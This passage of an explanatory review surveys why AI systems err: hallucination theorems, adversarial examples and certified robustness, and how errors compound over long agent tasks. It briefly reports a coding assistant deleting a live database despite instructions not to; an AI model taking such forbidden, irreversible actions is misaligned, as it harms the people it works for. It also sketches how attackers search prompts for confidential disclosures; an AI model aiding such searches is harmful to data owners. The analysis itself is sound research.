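Giving up calibration may not be enough to keep a model from stating falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's framework but drop the calibration condition and the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. They use a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training text. A model innovates if this rate is above zero.

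Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates has a hallucination rate above zero with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{K}{|U|}$$

The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model might produce. At most K of the statements in U, the set of unseen statements, are true, and each is equally likely to be true, so this one is true with probability at most K/|U|. If it is false, the model sometimes hallucinates.

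They also show that most of what such a model invents is false. With g(U) for the innovation rate and g(H) for the hallucination rate, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is once more a chance of failure:

$$g(H)\;\ge\;g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

If one unseen statement in a million is true and δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. Limiting that output to a single unseen statement doesn't help, since that statement is almost certainly false too.

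This bound does not include the size of the training set. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of documents and eventually makes the bound useless, which left some hope that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone can't do so in a model that innovates. More data still shrinks the missing mass, so a calibrated model invents less, but what it does invent is no more likely to be true.

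The theorem's significance depends on its definition of truth, which counts a statement as true if the source distribution can produce it and false otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct sentence that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is even more restrictive, because it rules out generalisation. A model that has learned to add can be right every time it adds two numbers it has not seen together. The theorem is convincing for facts such as people's birthdays or what they ate for lunch, where no learner could do better with the same data, but it does not apply to arithmetic.

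Das and Srivastava's experiment provides little evidence that the result applies more widely. They trained simple models, which predict each word from at most six previous ones, on 2,350 customer reviews. A human judge and four language models decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely followed the innovation rate. But models that use so few previous words produce garbled sentences when they depart from their training text, so the test mostly measured fluency. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models, and suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even while the model keeps innovating.

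### What it costs to avoid falsehoods

A model that only repeats accurate training text escapes all these bounds, but it loses breadth, the range of valid outputs a model can produce. According to *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), a system that memorises its examples avoids hallucination but has no breadth, whereas one that can output every possible string has complete breadth but no protection against hallucination.

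In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan began a line of theory that studies cases between the extremes. A learner sees valid strings from an unknown language one at a time and must produce new valid strings, without feedback on whether they are valid. They proved that if the language belongs to a list of candidates, even an infinite one, the learner can reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid. This doesn't contradict Das and Srivastava, because the candidate languages have structure, so the strings the learner has seen are evidence about the rest of the language.

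Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm suffers from mode collapse, so it ends up producing only a narrow part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this trade-off between hallucination and breadth. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires the learner to achieve breadth in good time, and finds that this is often impossible without hallucination. It concludes that some hallucination makes broad learning possible, and that a learner can minimise it but not remove it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a learner to keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. Each increase in this limit makes more collections of languages learnable,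 but some cannot be learned whatever the limit.

### The diagonal argument

Another kind of proof does not use probabilities. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world in which a function f gives exactly one correct output for every input. They define a language model as any program that always finishes and returns an output, and it can learn from any number of correct examples. They say that a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

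The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, and a list of all possible questions. Each row below holds one model's answers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
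| Model 3 | 9 | 7 | **5** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The proof defines the correct answers by adding one to each number on the diagonal. Model 1 is then wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the infinite list. The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question k differs from the answers of models 1 through k. Model k is then wrong about question k and every later question, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

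The construction works for any single model and for any family of models that a program can list. One such family contains all programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and Xu and colleagues place every language model proposed so far in it. They conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. This applies to self-correction, because a model that rereads and revises its answers is still a program and so is another row in the table. The theorem does not cover search engines and databases, because they can supply information about f beyond the training examples.

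The construction starts with a list of models, then defines a truth that makes each of them fail. For each truth constructed this way, some program gets every answer right. In the table above, a program that answers 5, 3 and 6 makes no mistakes. But no single learner can eventually master every truth that a program could compute. This is a limit on learners in general, and it gives no reason to think that medicine or arithmetic resembles a function designed to make a model fail.

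Xu and colleagues offer some natural examples. A model asked to list every string of 60 letters that uses only "a" and "b" would have to write more than a quintillion strings, and any model whose running time grows only as a power of the length must fail once the strings are long enough. For some questions in logic, no program can always give the right answer. In both cases, a model could say that it can't answer. This counts as an error in their formal world because each input has only one correct output, but they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also acknowledge that their theorems don't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities.

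### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the diagonal argument. They allow each question to have several acceptable answers, and prove that there is one fixed truth on which every program errs infinitely often. Of all these theorems, this comes closest to showing that no predictor could avoid an error, though it covers only predictors that run on a computer. Every question has an acceptable answer, but no program can produce one for all of them, so the errors do not depend on noise or missing information.

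Infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question numbered above 20 wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users see one about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can, with enough data, push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever questions people ask. The result holds if all the training answers are acceptable and the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. Their proof uses a rote memoriser, which stores an answer to every short question in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. With a suitable length limit, long questions are rare, and with enough data, the memoriser will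 have stored answers to nearly all the short questions people ask.

The method needs a huge amount of data. Even with only 26 letters and no spaces, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Without assumptions about the truth, no other method needs much less data in the worst case. The result therefore isn't evidence that real models can reach a negligible error rate, but it does show that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations users see. Suzuki and colleagues attribute those to the data or the algorithms.

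Their theorem is also compatible with the statistical bounds, because the birthday theorem applies long before a memoriser has seen nearly every question that people ask. Once it has, the missing mass is close to zero, and so is the minimum hallucination rate.

### When the future differs from the past

The memoriser's guarantee fails if later questions don't resemble the training questions. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, uses this point to argue that hallucination is inevitable. He separates false memorisation, in which a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, in which it extends a pattern to a new case and gets it wrong. Developers can in principle correct every error of memorisation, because the training data is finite. Xu argues that they can't do the same for errors of generalisation in an open world,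 where the future may not match the past and nobody knows all the tasks in advance. He rejects the diagonal argument as an account of hallucination, partly because real inputs have limited length and are therefore finite in number.

Bowen Xu uses the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which receives food at the same time every day and expects it on the day of its slaughter. More data from earlier days would only have made the turkey more confident. Xu grants that a model could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", but argues that a useful system can't say it about everything outside its records. If someone tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. A second model trained to catch the first one's errors would also have to generalise.

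Bowen Xu's argument is philosophical and gives no minimum error rate. It draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is better than another without assumptions about future cases. The theorem supports the claim that no learner can guarantee correct answers from past data alone, but this doesn't mean the learner will be wrong, since many regularities continue to hold. Xu also accepts that a system can correct a particular false generalisation once its data include a counterexample, though it may still err on cases it hasn't seen.

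## Errors on inputs chosen by an attacker

An error rate is an average over the inputs that happen to arrive. If a spam filter misses one spam message in 10,000, its users will hardly notice. But a spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through, then send that version to everyone, and the filter will miss it every time. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, point out that deleting an ordinary word like "just" might be enough to get a message through.

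An error rate measured on ordinary inputs does not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. The risk then depends on whether any of the inputs the attacker can submit cause errors, and on how hard those inputs are to find.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that a system gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the system gets right. For images, "slightly" means that the distance between the two is at most some threshold ε. Researchers mostly use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If an attacker changes every value by 2/255 of its range, the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.008 and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.43.

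Robust accuracy is the probability that a classifier h gives the right answer y for an input x and for everything close to it:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=P_{(x,y)}\big[\,h(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

If each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, there are up to 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions, so nobody can check every x'. Researchers therefore use two measures that give an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images on which a standard set of attacks finds no error. This is the upper bound, because a better attack could find more errors. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a mathematical proof rules out any change of answer within the threshold. It can be lower than the true robust accuracy because a classifier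 can be robust on an image without anyone being able to prove it.

Researchers are interested in proofs because so many defences have failed. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that new attacks quickly broke most defences, including a whole group presented at a single conference in 2018. The main exception is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images altered to fool it.

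### Rare errors close to almost everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task without noise or ambiguity. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, either on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new random points. But the researchers found errors by searching along the surface of the inner sphere from random starting points. These errors were an average of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

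*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how a classifier's errors can be rare and still be close to a given input. Suppose we make many noisy copies of an image by adding to each pixel value an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the noise doesn't change the right answer, and that the classifier is wrong about a fraction μ of the copies.

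The simplest case is a classifier whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary at distance t from the image. Whether a copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise has moved it in one direction, straight towards the boundary. That movement is normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. Therefore

$$\mu=\Phi(-t/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

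where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, μ is 1% and σ is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

Random noise changes the input in all n directions, so its typical length is σ√n. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, that length is about 39. Noise of this length causes an error only 1% of the time, but a deliberate change about 170 times shorter is enough to cause one. Spread evenly over the image, that change is about 0.0006 per value, which is too small to see.

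Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape. Of all the regions that contain a fraction μ of the copies, the region beyond a flat boundary is the one that stays furthest from the other copies. So for any classifier at all,

$$P\big[\text{a copy lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of an error}\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

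The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With the numbers above, at least half the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

This guarantee applies to the noisy copies. For the original image, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks and found that most images came close to the prediction. For example, an ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189. But they also found an error of another kind at only 0.024, so the formula is a rough guide for any single image. The prediction was least accurate for a network with adversarial training, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

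Lowering a network's error rate on noisy inputs increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. With σ = 0.1, raising the median distance from 0.23 to 1 would require an error rate below 1 in 10²³, which is far lower than networks achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new noisy images.

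### Whether such errors are inevitable

For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues prove that any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere has errors at an average distance of at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, a model with 1% error makes errors on inputs about 0.1 away from a typical point. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit, so a flaw in any one design cannot explain the result.

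The theorem does not constrain a model that makes no errors, and such models exist for this task. A small network of a suitable design learned to separate the spheres perfectly when given unlimited training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that needs only a modest amount of data to make almost no errors on the spheres, whether or not the inputs are adversarial.

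Shafahi and colleagues prove a stronger result, which applies even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. They treat each possible image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier must give every point in the cube a label. Take any class that receives at most half of the cube, which is true of every class except possibly one. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class, with a probability of at least

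$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^{2}}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U_c measures how concentrated the class is. It is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. Images spread evenly over the whole cube would have a density of 1.

The strength of this guarantee depends on U_c. If the images of a class are spread evenly over the cube, U_c is 1, and at least 99.97% of them are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an adversarial example. But such images look like television static. If the images instead use only half the range of each pixel value and are spread evenly within it, U_c is 2 to the power of 150,528 for 224 × 224 colour images. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, which is enough to change every pixel value by a third of its full range. Photographs are much more concentrated than this, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

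Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of distance, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. They also show that having many dimensions doesn't by itself make images easier to attack. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block, for example, leaves the best possible robustness per pixel unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that may answer "I don't know", although an attacker could then push images into that category.

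Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and real data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their trained network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. They then constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59. No trained network had these errors, but they show that a 1% error rate on digits doesn't force the errors to be close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

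Another objection is that people usually recognise the altered pictures easily, so a robust classifier seems to exist already. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated. So if human vision is robust, at least some natural images violate the assumption that classes are widely spread. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also objects that the geometric proofs fail if natural images lie far from the boundaries of their classes.

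The comparison with people is good evidence that networks could do better, but it doesn't show how much better. Attackers designed those pictures to fool networks, and nobody can run the same search for pictures that fool people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images altered to fool their best network. They estimated from this small study that people classify about 90% of attacked images correctly, and attributed the other 10% to images that no longer fit their original labels. A person's answer for such an image may be correct even though the benchmark counts it as an error.

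### Stable networks that training does not find

Even when a robust network exists, training may not produce it. Gilmer and colleagues started a network at weights that separated the two spheres perfectly, then trained it further. The average loss on new points went down, but within 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall even as the network gets worse in a few very rare directions.

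Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove a general result of this kind. It concerns networks with the common ReLU non-linearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For infinitely many two-class tasks, and for suitable distributions of data, three things hold with high probability once there is enough data:

- Some network of any given size classifies all the training and test examples correctly.
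- Every network of that size is unstable. A single tiny change, which alters at most two of the input values, spoils its output on several of the examples at once.
- A network of a different size is right on all the examples and on everything within a small distance of them.

The tasks that Bastounis and colleagues study have no noise, so the Bayes error is zero. They conclude that stable and accurate networks exist but that standard methods don't find them, because developers fix a network's size before training and a stable network's size must depend on the data. Adversarial training doesn't help as long as the size stays fixed. They stress that their theorem only rules out solving the problem with standard methods.

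The proof also suggests that the network fails because it learns a feature that predicts the right answer well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already found that such features are widespread in standard image datasets. The network is using a real pattern in its data, so the failure is quite unlike a programming error.

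It is less clear how much the theorem explains about actual networks. The amount of data it requires grows with the product of the layers' widths, raised to the power of 1.5. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each, that is roughly 10⁴⁵ examples, times an unspecified constant. Unless the constant is extraordinarily small, no real training set is large enough for the theorem to apply to such a network. The distance within which the stable network is certain to be right also shrinks as the data grows. Since no network of the fixed size is stable, the immediate obstacle is the network's size rather than the training algorithm.

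Bastounis and colleagues also proved that, in some standard training problems, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute it with probability greater than one half.

### An estimated ceiling and the best results

Zhang and Sun look for a limit on robust accuracy that applies to every classifier. They consider a classifier that must give the same label to every point within ε of an image. If the regions around a cat picture and a dog picture overlap, no classifier can label both regions correctly. Spreading labels over these regions can increase the overlap between the classes and so raise the Bayes error, but it can never lower it.

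Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is estimated to be at most 67.49% when each input value can change by up to 2/255. The best certified result cited alongside that estimate, from 2023, is 62.84%.

This ceiling is probably too low. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 kept 75.28% accuracy when a strong set of attacks could change each value by up to 8/255. Any image that withstands all changes of up to 8/255 also withstands all changes of up to 2/255. So if the ceiling were right, the attacks must have missed errors within 2/255 on nearly 8% of the images, which is possible but unlikely. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of each class from a limited number of pictures in 3,072 dimensions, and a poor estimate can make classes appear to overlap more than they do.

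Making a network robust to attack reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The same network makes errors on 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended classifier. Part of this difference comes from the networks' designs, so Bunzel also compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same or similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmark settings.

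Larger networks alone are unlikely to match human accuracy on images altered by an attacker. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and predict that accuracy on such images will level off near 90%, about the same as their estimate for people. Reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI chips. The researchers consider better algorithms, network designs and training images more promising, along with attacks that don't change what a picture shows.

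One of the two main techniques for producing certificates limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a two-class network answers according to the sign of its output, and the output changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the output for an image is 0.5 and K is 1, no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a safe value for K, but it is often too large to be useful. With ten layers whose limits are each 2, K is 1,024 and the guaranteed distance is about 0.0005. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep each layer's limit at 1 with matrices that preserve lengths. They report the best certified results for this technique on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with networks of up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier networks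 of this type.

The other technique, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If 99% of the copies with σ = 0.1 receive the same answer, changing the majority requires moving the image by at least 0.23, the same distance as in the calculation by Ford and colleagues. Because the technique can test only a sample of copies, its guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 81%, 63% and 52% at ℓ2 distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

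Some of the newest results are lower than earlier ones. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% at a distance of 0.75 and presents this as better than every method in its comparison, but the 2019 figure is 52%. For limits on the change to each pixel, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks, although SortNet, a more specialised design, still does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

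### Language models

These certificates are hard to extend to language models because text has no equally natural measure of a small change. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. An attacker also doesn't have to stay close to any starting text, so a guarantee about small edits would cover only a fraction of the possible attacks.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues noted that there was no strong defence even for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in only ten categories. They saw this as a sign that making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or even impossible, and noted that such models are already expensive to train without any defence. They based this judgement mostly on images and did not prove that it holds for language.

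A low average error rate does little to protect a chatbot or a spam filter from an attacker. Suppose a chatbot discloses confidential information in response to one prompt in a million. Someone who sends a million random prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one disclosure, and someone who learns from each reply may need far fewer. Developers can make these errors harder to find by limiting how many prompts a user sends and keeping the model's weights secret. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may fail in practice if errors are too hard to find, for example because the attacker can't see how the classifier works. Developers who publish a model's weights give up both protections, since anyone can then search for errors on their own computers.

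## Measured error rates and how errors add up over long tasks

Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right when asked each question once. Someone who gives a model the same kind of job every day, or a job with many steps, needs to know how often it gets everything right. The two figures can differ greatly, even when nobody is attacking the system.

### Right once and right every time

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each of k independent attempts. Researchers use two measures of its success:

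$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If each of four independent attempts has a 90% chance of being right, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. Pass@k suits tasks such as writing formal proofs, where a program can throw away the failures. If nobody checks the answers, pass^k is more relevant.

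In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied both measures to questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or code. The strictest measure, family pass^4, credits a family only when 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all correct.

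Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt and solved every family at least once. On the stricter family pass^4 measure, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% on a single attempt and 92.4% on family pass^4. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4 and that the weakest model scored 18.6%.

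### Errors that cluster

The fall from about 97% to 86% looks like a sign of erratic behaviour, but independent errors would have caused a larger fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right with probability

$$0.97^{16}\approx 61\%$$

For accuracies between 96% and 98%, the expected range is 52% to 72%. All five leading models did better than that.

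Astra's errors are unevenly distributed. It gets 2.2% of its answers wrong, an average of 0.35 errors per set of 16. Only 7.6% of the sets contain any errors, so those sets must average about 4.6 errors each. If the errors were independent, 30% of the sets would contain at least one, and those sets would average 1.2 errors each.

A model would produce roughly these figures if it nearly always failed one prompt in about 1 of every 13 families and almost never failed anything else. Errors spread over several prompts in the same families would also fit. In either case, Astra's 2.2% error rate averages many questions it answers very reliably with a few it often gets wrong. Asking those few again helps less than you would expect from the overall error rate.

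However, Astra's 7.6% corresponds to only about ten of the 136 families, so a few unusual questions could change the score by several points.

### What the exam does not measure

These figures are not error rates for everyday questions, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the seed questions. They wrote new questions in May and June 2026 and gave each one four times to five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one of these 20 attempts went wrong and reviewers agreed that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

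This filter favours questions that models tend to get wrong. If errors were independent, a question that each panel model answered correctly 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts, compared with 2% for a question they answered correctly 99.9% of the time. The leading models would therefore probably score higher on a random selection of equally easy questions. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the filter may also have slightly disadvantaged the companies with two models on the panel.

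The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but Faisal gives their average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, lower than that of the top five models. The raters may have been careless rather than unable to see the answer. The published comparison doesn't include anyone giving 16 answers per family.

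Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), which explains some of this concentration. Even so, the figures imply that models went wrong at least about twice as often on prompts with images as on those with only text. Kelly and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols, probably because a model that has misread an image is still reasoning from the wrong facts.

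### Answers that change from one day to the next

People usually repeat a question days apart, and by then the company may have updated the chatbot or the chatbot may find different web pages. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff examined the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable and accurate. The charity found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Outdated information and rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom caused recurring problems.

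In a separate trial, the charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the mistake. When a chatbot cited an article, the correction probably came from new information on the web, since a random change in sampling wouldn't supply a fact-checking article. Different chatbots also made the same errors. Most of them wrongly described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real, so asking a second chatbot would often have confirmed the mistake.

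### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter more when one answer depends on many steps. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success})=(1-e)^n$$

With e = 1%, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this formula to argue that language models that write one token at a time are fundamentally limited. In his version, e is the chance that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so the chance that an answer is right falls exponentially with its length.

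*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that the formula assumes that the accuracy of each step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself. The usual reply to LeCun rejects the assumption about correction. A model that writes a wrong line in a calculation can notice the mistake and continue from the last correct line, so one wrong token need not make the final answer wrong.

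How much self-correction helps depends on the share of errors the model catches. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error each time it attempts a step, catches and redoes 90% of its wrong steps, and never rejects a correct one. The chance that an error survives falls to about 0.1% per step, and the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. If the model catches only half its errors, the success rate is about 60%. Unless it catches every error, either immediately or later, its success rate still falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly than without correction.

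Some steps can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Noticing such a mistake afterwards is little help if there is no backup.

The same arithmetic also supports a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps, H, at which a model with step accuracy p still succeeds with probability s:

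$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task half the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes a 693-step task as often. This improvement makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it looks negligible on a test of single steps. Progress can therefore seem to level off on short questions while it remains rapid on long tasks. Researchers have completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error by sampling a model's answer several times at every step and choosing among the answers by vote.

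### A half-life for AI agents

Counting steps is difficult outside artificial tasks. Nobody knows, for example, how many steps it takes to fix a piece of software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the METR data that Sinha and colleagues cite, the horizon of the leading models was doubling about every seven months.

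In a 2025 essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success declines with length. An agent (a model that carries out a task by taking actions) has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, as measured in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The agent's success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, just as the amount of a radioactive substance does. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon,

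$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. The table gives the task lengths it implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 9 minutes |
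| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 52 seconds |

An agent that often finishes a full day's work may be dependable only on tasks that take a few minutes. If the 50% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time) doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, or three and a half years.

METR's later results suggest that the hazard is not constant. METR estimates 80% horizons from a fitted curve that doesn't assume a constant hazard. In November 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Both of METR's estimates are very uncertain, particularly the 50% one, because METR had few tasks that long. But the difference suggests that the tasks the model could complete reliably were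 even shorter, relative to its 50% horizon, than the half-life model implies.

Differences between tasks could explain the gap, much as differences between questions explain the clustered errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Suppose an agent has no risk of failing on half of all tasks and a 2% risk at each step on the other half. The average risk per step starts at 1%, yet the agent succeeds on 57% of tasks with 100 steps, compared with 37% if every task carried a 1% risk per step. The agent mostly fails the risky tasks early, so as tasks get longer, a larger share of its successes comes from the safe half. This lengthens the 50% horizon a lot but barely changes the 99% horizon, which depends on failures that occur almost immediately.

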